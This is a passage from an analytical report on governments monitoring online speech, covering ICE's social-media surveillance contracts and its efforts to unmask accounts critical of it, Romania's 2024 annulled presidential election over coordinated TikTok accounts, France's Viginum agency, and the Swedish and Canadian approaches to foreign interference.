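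ICE has bought several other tools that overlap with Zignal's. EFF lists $5 million for two Pen Link products, Tangles and Webloc. Tangles links a person's posts, locations and photos with those of friends and family, and Webloc gathers the locations of millions of phones from data brokers. ICE also has a $4.2 million contract for ONYX, which Fivecast promises will track "shifts in sentiment and emotion" and rate how risky a person is. A third supplier, ShadowDragon, monitors more than 200 websites.

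ICE also plans to spend $20 million to $50 million on an office where at least 30 staff would search social media around the clock for leads for immigration raids. Thirty people working in shifts could read only a tiny fraction of 8 billion posts a day, so the software's ranking would largely determine which ones they see. The AI developer Anthropic has refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance, but ICE has many other suppliers.

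EFF is suing the government over this monitoring, so it has an interest in making the tools sound powerful, as do the companies that sell them. The companies' advertising and prices don't show how well the tools work.

### Unmasking accounts that criticise ICE

The government can try to identify the people behind anonymous accounts, including citizens, who have no visas to revoke. ICE can demand registration and login records from a platform with an administrative subpoena, which it issues without a judge's prior approval. The platform can hand over the records or refuse and make the government go to court. Account holders can object only if someone tells them about the demand in time.

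According to EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union has sued ICE over a subpoena seeking to make Meta identify the owner of an account giving advice to protesters. The administration has also tried to use a grand jury, which works in secret, to identify a Reddit user who criticised ICE, according to a headline in The Intercept's *ICE Is Paying a Controversial AI Firm to Hide the Identities*.

EFF has its own lawsuit over government pressure on Apple and Google to remove apps, such as ICEBlock, that let people report sightings of ICE agents. Trump's supporters made a very similar complaint about officials who flagged election posts to platforms before 2025. These apps could help someone attack agents, but they could also help people film an arrest or stay away from it.

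The risk to officers is the government's best argument for monitoring its critics. Publishing an agent's home address endangers the agent's whole family, and an employer has good reason to look for such posts. In a 2026 memo obtained by The Intercept, ICE told its staff about a "Doxing Mitigation Initiative" that would use AI to look for doxing, which means publishing somebody's private details without their consent. The supplier was ZeroFox, a security company, according to the memo. The Department of Homeland Security had signed a $15 million contract with ZeroFox in July.

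ZeroFox's record shows how such software can misjudge people. During the unrest in Baltimore in 2015, after Freddie Gray died following his arrest, the company offered the city its services for free and sent police a list of "threat actors" that classified peaceful protest organisers as physical threats. ZeroFox's founders said at the time that the ratings were probably based on follower counts, and that "physical" meant only that the people were active offline. By that account, a large following could make an organiser look dangerous to police.

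The contract is for HSI's Office of Intelligence, which compiled the reports on student protesters. It is unclear how the initiative will work, and neither ICE nor ZeroFox answered The Intercept's questions. An ICE official, speaking anonymously, feared that the agency would use the initiative to find whistleblowers, but there is no evidence that this has happened. A search limited to home addresses, phone numbers and relatives' names would protect officers and seldom pick up their critics' posts. If ICE also searched for officers' names or faces, it would collect news reports and videos of arrests, which the public needs to hold the agency to account.

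### How far the targets are the opposition

None of the five people whose files Young examined belonged to a rival party trying to replace Trump. They were not citizens, so they could not vote in federal elections. Öztürk's article addressed her university's president. The largest campus protests were in spring 2024, when Joe Biden was president and his government also firmly supported Israel. Trump first promised the deportations in October 2023, when he was in opposition.

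Still, the protesters belonged to a movement that included citizens and publicly contested the government's foreign policy. If foreign students and professors leave a protest group, its citizen members lose organisers, speakers and allies. The effect on the unions could be more direct, because they campaign on domestic policy and encourage their members to take part in politics.

The government has also moved closer to punishing views on domestic politics. On October 14, 2025, the State Department revoked six foreigners' visas over comments about the murder of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist and ally of Trump, and published examples of the comments. Because Kirk was a figure in American politics, the link to foreign policy is much weaker than in the cases about Gaza.

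Accounts that criticise ICE fit the definition of opposition best. Immigration enforcement is one of the incumbent's central policies, and a citizen who runs such an account can vote against him and persuade others to do the same. There is less public evidence about these accounts than about the students, and it concerns subpoenas and a grand jury rather than AI. There is no public evidence that ICE used its monitoring tools to choose any of the accounts that officials have tried to unmask.

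## Romania: an election annulled over coordinated accounts

On December 6, 2024, two days before the runoff, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had campaigned largely on TikTok, had won the first round, in which more than nine million people voted. The intelligence services suspected that coordinated accounts, hidden money and a foreign state had helped him. Officials in the other countries covered so far used what they found on social media to flag posts, block accounts or detain people, but in Romania such findings helped cancel an election.

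There is fairly good evidence that somebody organised and secretly paid for part of Georgescu's support. The evidence is much weaker that Russia ran the operation or that the operation decided the result.

### Twelve days from the vote to the annulment

Georgescu won 22.94% of the vote on November 24, a result few polls had predicted. The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) describes what followed. On November 28 President Klaus Iohannis convened the Supreme Council of National Defence, which includes ministers and the heads of the intelligence services. The council announced that there had been cyberattacks aimed at influencing the election. It also said that TikTok had given one candidate massive exposure and had not labelled his videos as those of a presidential candidate, although the election authority required it to. The council did not name him,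 but the public easily worked out who he was.

The Constitutional Court had meanwhile ordered a recount after complaints from losing candidates, and on December 2 it confirmed the result. Two days later Iohannis declassified the notes that the intelligence services had prepared for the council. The court then reopened the matter on its own initiative and unanimously annulled the whole election after Romanians abroad had started voting in the runoff.

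*Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the court's three main grounds. One candidate had gained an unfair advantage through the misuse of platforms' algorithms and the hidden use of digital technologies and AI. Material promoting him lacked the labels that election law requires. He had also declared zero campaign spending, which the intelligence notes contradicted.

Foreign interference was not one of these grounds. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) notes that the ruling does not explicitly mention it, although the judges relied partly on information from Romania's foreign intelligence service and referred to national sovereignty. Many later accounts do not make this clear. For example, *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election* (2025), a journal article, describes the ruling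 as a response to revelations about "large-scale foreign disinformation".

The role of AI is also unclear. Dobrescu's summary of the ruling identifies no particular AI tool or AI-generated video. The most important AI system in the case was probably TikTok's own recommendation algorithm, which selects the videos people see.

### Four claims that need different evidence

"Interference" combines four claims: that accounts coordinated, that they deceived voters (for instance by hiding who paid them), that a foreign state controlled them, and that they changed how people voted. The court's critics and defenders often argue about it as if it were a single fact. The table shows how far each main item of evidence supports each claim.

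| Evidence | Coordination | Deception | Foreign control | Effect on votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 accounts reportedly active at the same time | Suggests it | Possible | Alleged | No |
| Instructions to supporters on Telegram | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Networks that TikTok removed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Payments of $381,000 to TikTok users | Suggests it | Yes, if undisclosed | No | No |
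| Unlabelled videos and zero declared spending | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cyberattacks on election systems | No | No | Weak sign | No |
| Rise from 3% in polls to 23% of the vote | No | No | No | Suggests some cause, but not which |

### The accounts

The domestic intelligence service, SRI, reported that about 25,000 TikTok accounts linked to Georgescu's campaign became very active two weeks before the first round. Of these, 797 were created in 2016 but had been mostly inactive until November 11, 2024. Hundreds of old accounts becoming active at the same time would be a good sign of coordination, because people who buy accounts often prefer old ones that look established.

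The service also described a Telegram channel that gave supporters material to post and advice on getting it past TikTok's moderators. The channel could explain why so many accounts behaved alike, but it does not show whether volunteers or paid operators ran them. The declassified notes did not include a list of the accounts, a detection method or an error rate that outsiders could use to check the 25,000 figure.

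TikTok's own findings are inconclusive. Soon after the first round, it reported removing a network of 78 accounts that had promoted Georgescu and had fewer than 2,000 followers in total. In December it removed a network of about 27,000 accounts that had used a seller of fake engagement to promote Georgescu and the Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR), a nationalist party.

In February 2026 the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee published extracts from TikTok's submissions to the European Commission, which was investigating how the company had handled the election. TikTok had told the Commission that it had neither found nor received evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign. The committee, which accuses European authorities of censorship, treats this as seriously weakening the case for the annulment.

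TikTok's statement casts doubt on the most widely quoted number. The company has internal account data that an intelligence service would have to request, but it also had a reason to play down the problem, because the Commission could fine it. The statement is compatible with TikTok's removal of the larger network, since a seller of fake engagement can promote a candidate without any link to his campaign. The statement also does not rule out smaller networks or paid influencers.

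Democracy Reporting International's *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025) counts 735 TikTok accounts that impersonated parties or candidates across five European elections in 2024 and 2025. TikTok removed 78.9% of them after the group reported them. The paper concludes that coordinated inauthentic behavior is a persistent threat but limited in quantity, and that people should not overestimate it. The count covers only one kind of fake account, so it cannot disprove SRI's figure.

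### The money

The payments to Georgescu's promoters are better evidence of wrongdoing than the number of accounts. According to The Brussels Times' *ECHR rejects appeal against Romanian presidential election annulment*, the Romanian authorities reported that a TikTok user named Bogdan Peshir had paid $381,000 to users who promoted Georgescu between October 24 and November 24, the month before the vote.

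If the payments were for promotion, voters who saw the videos had a right to know about the payments, and somebody should have declared them as campaign spending. But the payer was Romanian, so his payments show foreign control only if investigators can trace the money to a foreign source. It also matters whether Georgescu knew, because the law may treat money that a rich admirer spends without asking the candidate differently from a secret donation to the campaign.

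Georgescu's declaration of zero spending is the easiest item for a court to check. The judges considered it common knowledge that campaigns cost a considerable amount. That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show how much he spent or who paid.

### What pointed to Russia

SRI reported more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems, and stolen logins for election websites had appeared on Russian cybercrime forums. The foreign intelligence service assessed more generally that Romania was a target of hostile Russian activity. These are reasons to suspect Russian involvement, but criminals of any nationality use such forums, and an attack on an election website doesn't show who was behind a set of TikTok accounts. The attacks did not visibly change the count either, since the court confirmed the result after ordering a recount.

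Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents offered "no concrete evidence of Russian interference" and no credible link between Georgescu and Russia. That is a fair criticism of what the public could read at the time. Intelligence services may hold better evidence that they could not publish without exposing a source, but a court that relies on such evidence asks voters to take it on trust.

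### Whether it changed the result

Nobody has published an estimate of how many votes the online campaign moved. President Nicușor Dan's office argued in November 2026 that the court did not need one. It said the distortion had clearly affected the outcome, since Georgescu had polled at 3% two weeks before the vote and then won 23% (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment*).

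Such a steep rise needs an explanation. Paid videos could have produced the same figures, but so could lawful videos that people liked, a late swing among voters angry with the main parties, or polls that had missed his supporters all along.

The answer also depends on which outcome is in question. Elena Lasconi, a liberal opposition candidate, finished second and beat Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu to the runoff by fewer than 3,000 votes. An online campaign that drew slightly more voters away from Ciolacu than from Lasconi could have decided which of them advanced. But Georgescu was about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, and about one in six of his voters would have had to stay at home for him to miss the runoff. Showing that the campaign put him there would take much more evidence.

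### The influencers that a governing party paid for

In one campaign described in the intelligence notes, more than 100 influencers posted under a hashtag about balance and integrity. They described the qualities of an ideal president without naming anyone, and many people wrote Georgescu's name in the comments. Officials compared the campaign to one that Russia had run in Ukraine.

In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money for this campaign to the National Liberal Party (PNL), which was then in government and had its own presidential candidate. The party denied paying to promote Georgescu. The agency that ran the campaign may have changed the message, other people may have hijacked the hashtag, or a slogan that named nobody may have helped the candidate with the most enthusiastic commenters. Some critics suspect the party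 wanted a weak opponent in the runoff, but there is no public proof.

If Snoop's report is right, this campaign was coordinated and viewers were not told who had paid for it, as claimed. The claim of Russian backing would be wrong, at least for these influencers, because the money came from a Romanian governing party. The officials had relied on a resemblance to a Russian campaign, but influencer campaigns in any country tend to look alike because agencies recruit, brief and pay people in much the same way.

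The House committee cites the same reporting to argue that the supposed Russian operation was really domestic. That goes too far in the other direction, because the tax authority's finding explains only one hashtag and not the $381,000 in payments, the dormant accounts or the fake engagement.

### A new election without Georgescu

In March 2025 the election authority rejected Georgescu's candidacy in the new election, and the Constitutional Court upheld the decision. Prosecutors were investigating him by then, but no court had convicted him.

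Excluding the candidate from the repeat election was arguably more serious than the annulment. Voters can choose again after an annulment, but the exclusion removed an option before most of them had a chance to reconsider it. In most of the countries the Venice Commission surveyed in 2009, a candidate whose violations led to an annulment could still stand in the repeat election, although a criminal conviction could make him ineligible.

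AUR's leader, George Simion, took over much of Georgescu's support and won about 41% in the first round on May 4, 2025. Dan, the independent mayor of Bucharest, then beat him in the runoff on May 18 by about 54% to 46%.

### Who held power, and who gained

Two incumbents had an interest in the annulment. One was President Iohannis, who had declassified the notes before the ruling. He could not run again, and his term was due to end on December 21, 2024, but because of the annulment, the court ordered him to stay until a successor took office. He resigned in February 2025 under threat of impeachment.

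The other incumbent was the governing coalition of Ciolacu's Social Democrats and the PNL, whose candidates had both failed to reach the runoff. Ciolacu called the annulment "the only correct solution", according to European Interest. PISM (2024), a Polish research institute, reports that the PNL also considered it necessary, while AUR and another far-right party, S.O.S., joined Georgescu in calling it a judicial coup. Lasconi also condemned the ruling, although she would have faced Georgescu in the runoff.

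The governing parties therefore gained a second chance at a presidency they had just lost, but their joint candidate, Crin Antonescu, finished third in May 2025. Dan, who had not run in 2024 and belonged to neither party, gained the most.

The government's agencies had collected the evidence, the president had chosen when to release it, and politicians appoint the court's judges. None of this proves that the judges acted for the coalition, but a court in that position needs unusually strong and transparent reasons if the losing side is to accept its decision.

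### The annulment measured against European standards

The best defence of the annulment is that rules on campaign money and labelling mean little if a candidate can break them, win and keep the result. The Venice Commission accepts that gross violations can tilt an election even when nobody can count the votes affected. A court may then have to annul the result. The Commission also accepts that foreign influence can do as much harm as a candidate's violation, and that a court may take national sovereignty into account. With the runoff two days away, waiting was also risky, because removing a president after he takes office is much harder than repeating a vote.

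The Commission did not examine the facts of the Romanian case, so its report is not a verdict on the ruling. *The 2024 cancellation of the Romanian presidential elections violated several democratic standards*, by the Romanian rights group APADOR-CH, argues that the annulment fell short of several of the Commission's standards. Four of those standards raise particular difficulties for the ruling.

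A court must base an annulment on clearly established facts that prove significant violations. Dan's office concedes that the evidence was "incomplete at the time of the ruling" because the judges had no time to verify it thoroughly, though it says later checks confirmed it. That confirmation cannot show that the judges had enough evidence when they decided, even if they guessed correctly.

The violations must also be serious enough that they may have influenced the outcome. The Commission considers full proof of an effect "too high a hurdle", but it lists Romania among the countries that appear to require an effect to be more likely than not. A court that acts on its own initiative, as Romania's did, must itself explain why it believes the violations may have influenced the outcome. Comparing the polls with the result does not meet that test without evidence of what caused the difference.

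People affected by an annulment must be able to respond before the court decides. Georgescu complained that he had no chance to refute the accusations. Even at a short hearing, he might have been asked to explain why he declared zero spending, and the intelligence services might have had to explain how they counted the accounts.

Finally, a court may use classified intelligence only as context. Iohannis had declassified the notes, so the ruling did not rest on secret documents. But the standard is meant to let people check the evidence, and declassifying a summary does not let anyone check the data behind it. The Commission adds that success on social media does not by itself mean a candidate has broken the rules, and that a court must decide whether to attribute online support to his campaign.

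Defenders also point to precedents. The court's current president, Simina Tănăsescu, says that the Romanian annulment was not an isolated case in Europe, according to ACTMedia's *Ruling to annul elections was not only one of in Europe* (2026). Courts annulled presidential runoffs in Ukraine in 2004 and Austria in 2016. But the Ukrainian case concerned widespread fraud, and the Austrian one concerned postal votes and the early release of results. Judges in such cases can often compare the number of affected votes with the margin, but they cannot count the votes affected by a video.

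The European Court of Human Rights declared Georgescu's complaint inadmissible in a decision announced in March 2025, because the right to free elections in the European Convention covers the choice of a legislature and Romania's president is not part of one. It also found that his complaints about free expression and association lacked supporting arguments. The court's *Q&A* (2025) states that the court did not judge whether the election or its annulment was fair.

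### Prosecutions and disclosures since

Two years later, Romanians still have no full official account of what happened. AUR published its own report on November 23, 2026, and Dan's office replied that the report added nothing new to the legal debate. That week Dan said in Brussels that Russian interference had not been the legal basis for the annulment, then clarified within hours that Russia had still tried to manipulate the election. He also suggested that he might publish only a broader review of Russian influence, not a separate report on the annulment (Elbers, 2026, *2024*). On December 3 he said that a coming report would detail Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). Such connections could be important, but they would not by themselves show that Russia controlled the TikTok accounts.

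The main criminal case concerns events after the annulment, so a conviction could not justify that ruling. Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others went on trial in Bucharest on September 9, 2026. Prosecutors allege that Georgescu and Potra discussed using people with military training to turn protests against the annulment violent, according to Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026). Georgescu is also under house arrest in a separate case over an alleged fraud of more than €1 million.

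In November 2026 prosecutors charged Simion with inciting violence against the election officials who had rejected Georgescu's candidacy. Simion calls the case political retaliation, which prosecutors deny. Prosecuting threats against officials is legitimate, but the runner-up in the 2025 election now faces charges while his rival is president.

### What a court should require

A court asked to overturn an election result should first examine the accounts alleged to be coordinated. It needs the list of accounts, the method used to identify them, and data from the platform, and it should appoint independent experts to test them. The experts should run the same method on the supporters of every other candidate. If it also flags thousands of Lasconi's or Ciolacu's volunteers, the method is detecting ordinary campaigning.

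Coordination alone should never be enough to annul an election, because all campaigns organise their supporters. The court should also require proof of a serious violation, such as hidden payments or fake accounts, and decide whether the candidate took part in it. If the court cites foreign control, it should require evidence that connects a foreign state to this operation, such as bank transfers, login records or a witness. A resemblance to earlier foreign operations is not enough, as the PNL's hashtag shows.

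The effect on votes is harder to prove, but judges can at least ask for a range of estimates and compare it with the margin. Suppose unlawful videos reached three million voters. If the videos persuaded 1% of those voters to back Georgescu, he gained 30,000 votes, which could have changed who came second. The videos would have had to persuade nearly 12% to account for his 350,000-vote lead over third place. Experts could disagree about which figure is more realistic, but the public could follow the argument.

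All this takes longer than two days, which is a good reason to act earlier. The labelling rule was already in force during the campaign, and the Venice Commission recommends that authorities deal with campaign violations as soon as they occur. If officials had acted before November 24 by making TikTok label the videos and asking Georgescu to account for his spending, voters could have weighed the labels and his answers themselves.

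## France: an agency confined to foreign interference

French officials say the outcome they most want to avoid is an annulled election like Romania's. Their main defence is Viginum, an agency that looks for influence operations online and publishes its findings, during a campaign if necessary. It is allowed to work only on operations that come from abroad, a limit meant to keep it out of ordinary political debate in France.

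The incumbent is the government of President Emmanuel Macron, who cannot stand in the April 2027 presidential election. His opponents include the far-right National Rally (RN), the left-wing party France Unbowed (LFI) and the independence movement in the Pacific territory of New Caledonia. Viginum belongs to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister.

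The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 68* (2026), the transcript of a closed hearing on April 28, 2026, describes the agency's rules and methods in detail. Nicolas Roche, who heads the SGDSN, and Marc-Antoine Brillant, who heads Viginum, answered questions from members of most parties. Both know the rules well but were defending their own work.

### The four-part test

The government created Viginum by decree on July 13, 2021. That year the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, described the agency's job as detecting disinformation operations on online platforms and informing the public authorities. To count as "foreign digital interference", an operation must originate abroad and harm the fundamental interests of the nation. Its content must be manifestly inaccurate or misleading and must be spread deliberately and on a large scale by technical means, such as networks of fake accounts.

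Some hypothetical cases show where these conditions draw the line.

| Operation | Within the remit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fake French news site run from Russia spreads an invented scandal through bots | Yes | It can meet all four conditions |
| Opposition volunteers in Lyon all post the same wrong figure | No | It is domestic |
| A foreign politician attacks France openly to 60 million followers | No | Nobody is hiding |
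| A governing party in Paris secretly pays for fake accounts | No | It is domestic |

The second row describes a protection for the opposition that the British unit's remit and the Indian fact-check rule both lacked. The fourth row shows the drawback of that protection, because a network like Nicaragua's would fall outside Viginum's remit if the French government ran it.

Two of the conditions are looser than they look. The penal code's list of fundamental interests includes the nation's security, its diplomacy and the republican form of its institutions, and a minister could claim that much harsh criticism harms one of these. As for the condition about content, Brillant said that about 80% of operations exploit true material and only 20% invent something, so most operations can meet it only if their content is "misleading", which is much more a matter of judgment than whether it is false.

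Brillant told members that he talks only about foreign digital interference, never about false information. His analysts focus on how content spreads and who is hiding behind it. This approach is safer for the opposition than ruling on truth, as long as the analysts establish that an operation is foreign.

### Collecting and deleting posts

Viginum could not process personal data until the government issued a second decree, on December 7, 2021. Confrontations Europe (2024) notes that the government first had to consult the CNIL, France's data protection authority, and the Conseil d'État, its highest administrative court. A database of political posts also records the political opinions of the people who wrote them, which European law treats as sensitive.

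The agency may use only open sources and has none of the powers of an intelligence service. Until early 2026, it could collect data only from platforms with more than 5 million unique visitors a month. It must delete what it collects after a fixed period, which prevents both the present government and future ones from searching old data for critics.

A new decree in early 2026 merged the two earlier ones and relaxed both limits. It removed the 5-million threshold because some operations begin on very small platforms. It also slightly extended how long Viginum may keep data, so that analysts can recognise a foreign network when it returns. The CNIL had to approve the changes. The reasons are sound, but a local protest group might also organise on a small platform, and Roche described some of these platforms as much more private and closed.

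In return, the government strengthened the ethics and scientific committee, an outside body attached to the SGDSN that already reported publicly on Viginum's work. The committee now has wider powers to supervise daily operations, including data collection, and must publish an opinion on the agency's annual activity report. The British unit, whose remit grew with each crisis, had no comparable supervisor. But when Roche listed the French committee's powers, he did not mention any power to stop an investigation or order Viginum to delete a file.

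### An operation against an opposition party

Viginum's best test so far came during the March 2026 municipal elections, when it found an operation against LFI, one of the government's fiercest opponents.

Several websites and social media accounts had attacked the party and some of its candidates. Analysts investigate such a network by "pivoting" from one piece of data to the next until they find the account or site that first spread the material, then studying the technical setup around it. They can link a new operation to a network they already know in six hours, but an unfamiliar network can take two and a half months, which is longer than most campaigns.

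The agency therefore has to choose between watching an operation to learn who runs it and exposing it quickly. Outside elections, it usually watches. During the municipal campaign, it warned the candidates concerned and then published its findings in a weekly bulletin, before it knew who was behind the operation.

This led to a complaint of unequal treatment. Viginum had identified Storm-1516, a Russian operation, as the source of a smear against Pierre-Yves Bournazel, a candidate for mayor of Paris whom Macron's party supported. But the agency had named nobody for the operations against three LFI politicians, François Piquemal, Sébastien Delogu and David Guiraud. Arnaud Le Gall, an LFI member of parliament, suggested at the April hearing that officials find it easier to accuse a hostile state than a friendly one. He cited a report in the newspaper Le Canard enchaîné that Israeli companies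 were responsible for the operations against the three politicians.

Roche replied that his staff knew Storm-1516 extremely well, but that the other network was new. Three weeks later, Viginum's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, told another committee that the agency had traced the operation against LFI to a private company in Israel that sells online destabilisation campaigns. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 69* (2026), she said that open sources had not revealed the client's identity or even its country. Few people had seen the operation's material.

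The timing supports Roche's explanation, because the agency named the company's location once it had done more of the work. It would probably have stayed silent if its aim had been to protect Israel or harm LFI. But Viginum only gathers technical clues. France's intelligence services, which have wider powers, are responsible for finding proof of who ordered an operation, and nobody outside the state can tell whether those services know who the client was.

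The case is good evidence that an agency under the prime minister can defend an opposition party, but exposing this operation did the government little harm. A foreign operation that helped the government's own candidate would be a harder test.

Viginum cannot close accounts or sites itself. It reports fake accounts to the platforms, which check them against their own rules, and reports suspicious .fr addresses to Afnic, the association that manages the .fr domain. A network based in Russia had set up about 120 fake French local news sites since the summer of 2025. It filled them mostly with harmless local stories and slipped in criticism of the government or the mayor. Afnic asked the registered owners to confirm their identities. In 99% of cases nobody answered, and Afnic suspended the sites. The process takes about six days.

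That procedure punishes the use of a false identity, regardless of what the site said about the mayor. It would still be a problem for a French blogger with a good reason to stay anonymous, but it gives officials little chance to suppress criticism from people willing to identify themselves.

### The tools it has released

AI plays a supporting part in Viginum's work. Brillant attributed the agency's skill more to its analysts' expertise and methods than to its tools. But Viginum does have an AI laboratory, and in early 2025 it helped publish the code of a deepfake detector developed with PEReN, a government centre for expertise on digital platforms. A user enters the address of a video, and the program sends the video to about half a dozen open-source detectors and returns the probability that it is authentic. Brillant admitted that the program was imperfect, and South Korean organisations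 have since improved it.

Viginum has also released D3lta, a program that looks for duplicated text. It converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds posts whose numbers are close together, and then compares their wording and language to separate near-exact copies from paraphrases and translations. A Russian network that posts the same story in French and German would show up as a set of translations.

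The program would also pick out a French charity that campaigns in both languages. Like other coordination detectors, it cannot distinguish a party's volunteers from a covert network. Publishing the code at least lets outsiders test how often it picks out supporters of several parties, but it also lets any other government run it on its critics.

### French speech inside a foreign investigation

Roche said that the foreign limit protects France from mass surveillance of "what the French say to the French about the French". It does so only partly, because analysts usually can't know that an account is foreign until they have examined it, and they have to read the French posts around it to measure how far it has spread a message. The four conditions restrict what Viginum may report as interference much more than they restrict what it has to read.

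The politicians whom foreign accounts support are in a particularly awkward position. Viginum found that the Baku Initiative Group, a supposed non-governmental organisation from Azerbaijan, had used fake accounts to post about New Caledonia in 2023 and in 2024, when riots broke out there over voting rights. The accounts got only a few dozen views, but Brillant told members that the accounts had probably hardened the positions of some pro-independence leaders.

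He had just explained that no serious study had found a reliable way to measure the impact of such campaigns. New Caledonia's independence movement is also decades older than the accounts, and its leaders had their own reasons to oppose the change in voting rights. Brillant named nobody, but a minister could easily use a remark like his to dismiss the whole movement as a foreign project. The risk is greater when a report names a French politician whose posts foreign accounts have amplified, since the politician may only have expressed a view that a foreign state likes. A fair report would state whether there was evidence of contact, payment or coordination.

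Other politicians may also press the agency to look at domestic opponents. In a parliamentary inquiry into links between Islamist movements and elected officials, a questioner asked whether those movements' demands had converged with those of far-left politicians since the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023. The questioner then immediately raised Viginum and the foreign interference it had observed, according to the Assemblée nationale. There is no public evidence that Viginum acted on such a suggestion, or that it has compiled records of French critics as the British unit did.

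The RN's objection is different. Sylvie Josserand, one of its members of parliament, quoted a figure from a Viginum report that false information makes up only 0.16% of the time the French spend on media. She argued that officials in Brussels were exaggerating the threat to justify controls on speech. But she also called Viginum an essential tool whose effectiveness depends on its independence.

### Who decides what voters hear

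For the municipal elections, the government set up a network of officials to discuss Viginum's findings every week. It included the interior ministry, but also the ethics committee and two independent authorities: Arcom, which regulates broadcasting and online platforms, and the body that checks campaign accounts. The network published a bulletin every Friday, even if it had found nothing. A fixed schedule makes it harder for a government to publicise operations against its allies and keep quiet about the rest, although officials still choose what goes into each bulletin.

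The network detected four or five major operations, which targeted many parties. Viginum rated how visible each one was but did not estimate its effect on votes. In France only a court can decide, after the election, whether an operation distorted the result, and the judges consider the winning margin. This division of labour keeps French judges out of the position of the Romanian judges, who annulled a vote based on intelligence summaries.

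Roche chaired the network. He told members that he was a civil servant who protected the interests of the Republic, but that the cabinet had appointed him. He left open whether a more independent body should take over for 2027. The government has since announced a commission to inform the public about foreign interference during elections. Its independence will depend largely on who appoints its members.

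Ministers also control the agency's budget. In June 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu decided to give Viginum more resources before the presidential election (Paquette, 2026, *Ingérences étrangères*). The increase is a reasonable response to a growing threat, but a prime minister can also use this control to reward the agency or weaken it by cutting its funding.

Politicians can also announce findings themselves. In October, Interior Minister Laurent Nuñez said that about a hundred foreign digital operations had targeted the presidential election since the summer (David, 2026, *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d’opérations » numériques d’ingérences étrangères*). Such a total is a poor measure of the danger. Pro-Russian fakes about three presidential hopefuls, Édouard Philippe, Raphaël Glucksmann and Gabriel Attal, had received wide press coverage that summer, but RTL's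 *Ingérences russes* (2026) reported that very few people had seen the originals. The coverage probably reached many more voters than the fakes did, and it may even win a candidate sympathy.

### A bill without the foreign limit

France's strategy for 2026 to 2030, published in February 2026, gives Viginum more to do but does not remove the requirement that an operation be foreign. According to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update*, the strategy combines stricter enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, with more work on attribution and the risks of AI. It also creates an academy inside Viginum to train people to recognise manipulation.

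A bill that the government sent to the Conseil d'État in May 2026 comes closer to doing so, although its title refers to foreign interference. It would let a judge order hosting companies, or failing that internet providers, to stop the deliberate, massive and artificial or automated spread of manifestly inaccurate or misleading claims that could harm the nation's fundamental interests. These conditions closely match Viginum's, except that the operation does not have to come from abroad. Prosecutors and anyone with an interest in the case could apply for an order at any time.

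In its *Avis sur un projet de loi* (2026), the Conseil d'État, which also advises the government on draft laws, points out that the government's impact study described no domestic cases. It asks the government to supply evidence if it believes the risk is real. It also suggests a more accurate title for the bill, which would refer to protecting democratic life and leave out foreign interference.

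The opinion nevertheless accepts the procedure as proportionate, with some changes. The risk of harm would have to be serious and imminent, and publishers whom the judge had not heard could ask to have the order changed or lifted. Opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations would be exempt. A French judge would therefore have to examine whether a claim was false or misleading, a step Turkish judges can skip when they block an account. A future government could still try to use the procedure against a domestic campaign that posts misleading claims through automated accounts. The Senate was examining the bill in October, and senators thought it did not go far enough.

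The bill would leave Viginum's remit unchanged but alter the law around the agency, so a domestic campaign that Viginum may not investigate could still end up before a judge.

### Sweden: a separate agency with a public mission

Brillant told the Assemblée nationale that Sweden had the only agency equivalent to his. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which began work in January 2022, identifies and counters misleading information that hostile foreign powers direct at Sweden. It also trains public bodies, journalists and the population to resist such information. Laetitia Saint-Paul, a French member of parliament, said at the hearing that Swedes know their agency far better than the French know Viginum.

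The main difference is the agency's distance from ministers. Swedish agencies are separate from ministries, and the constitution forbids a minister to dictate how an agency applies the law or uses its authority over an individual in a particular case. A minister therefore cannot lawfully tell officials to go after a named critic, which would be the most direct form of capture. The government could still capture the agency more slowly, because it appoints the director-general, sets the agency's annual priorities and can rewrite its instructions by ordinance, without a vote in parliament.

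As in France, an agency limited to foreign interference misses covert activity by domestic parties. In May 2024 the broadcaster TV4 reported that the communications staff of the Sweden Democrats, a party whose votes kept the government in power, were running anonymous social media accounts. The party denied that this was a troll factory. Because a domestic party's accounts are outside the agency's remit, the public had to rely on journalists to uncover them.

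### Canada: five officials who must agree

Canada's system, created for the 2019 election, focuses on whether to warn voters. During a federal campaign, a panel of five senior civil servants receives intelligence about possible interference. They are the head of the civil service, the prime minister's national security adviser, and the top officials for justice, public safety and foreign affairs. If they agree that one or more incidents threaten the country's ability to hold a free and fair election, they inform the party leaders and the election authority and tell the public. Since 2021 the panel has also been able to consider domestic interference.

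The design prevents a prime minister who is running for re-election from announcing, a week before the vote, that a foreign state is helping a rival. No single official can do it either, because the panel decides by consensus. The weakness is that the panel may fail to issue a warning when one is needed. It issued none in 2019 or 2021.

In 2021, false claims circulated in Chinese-language media and on the messaging app WeChat about Kenny Chiu, a Canadian Conservative member of parliament, and his bill to create a register of foreign agents. Chiu, whose party was in opposition, lost his seat to the governing Liberals. The panel told voters nothing about the claims. Its members were unsure whether China was behind them and whether the problem was serious enough at the national level.

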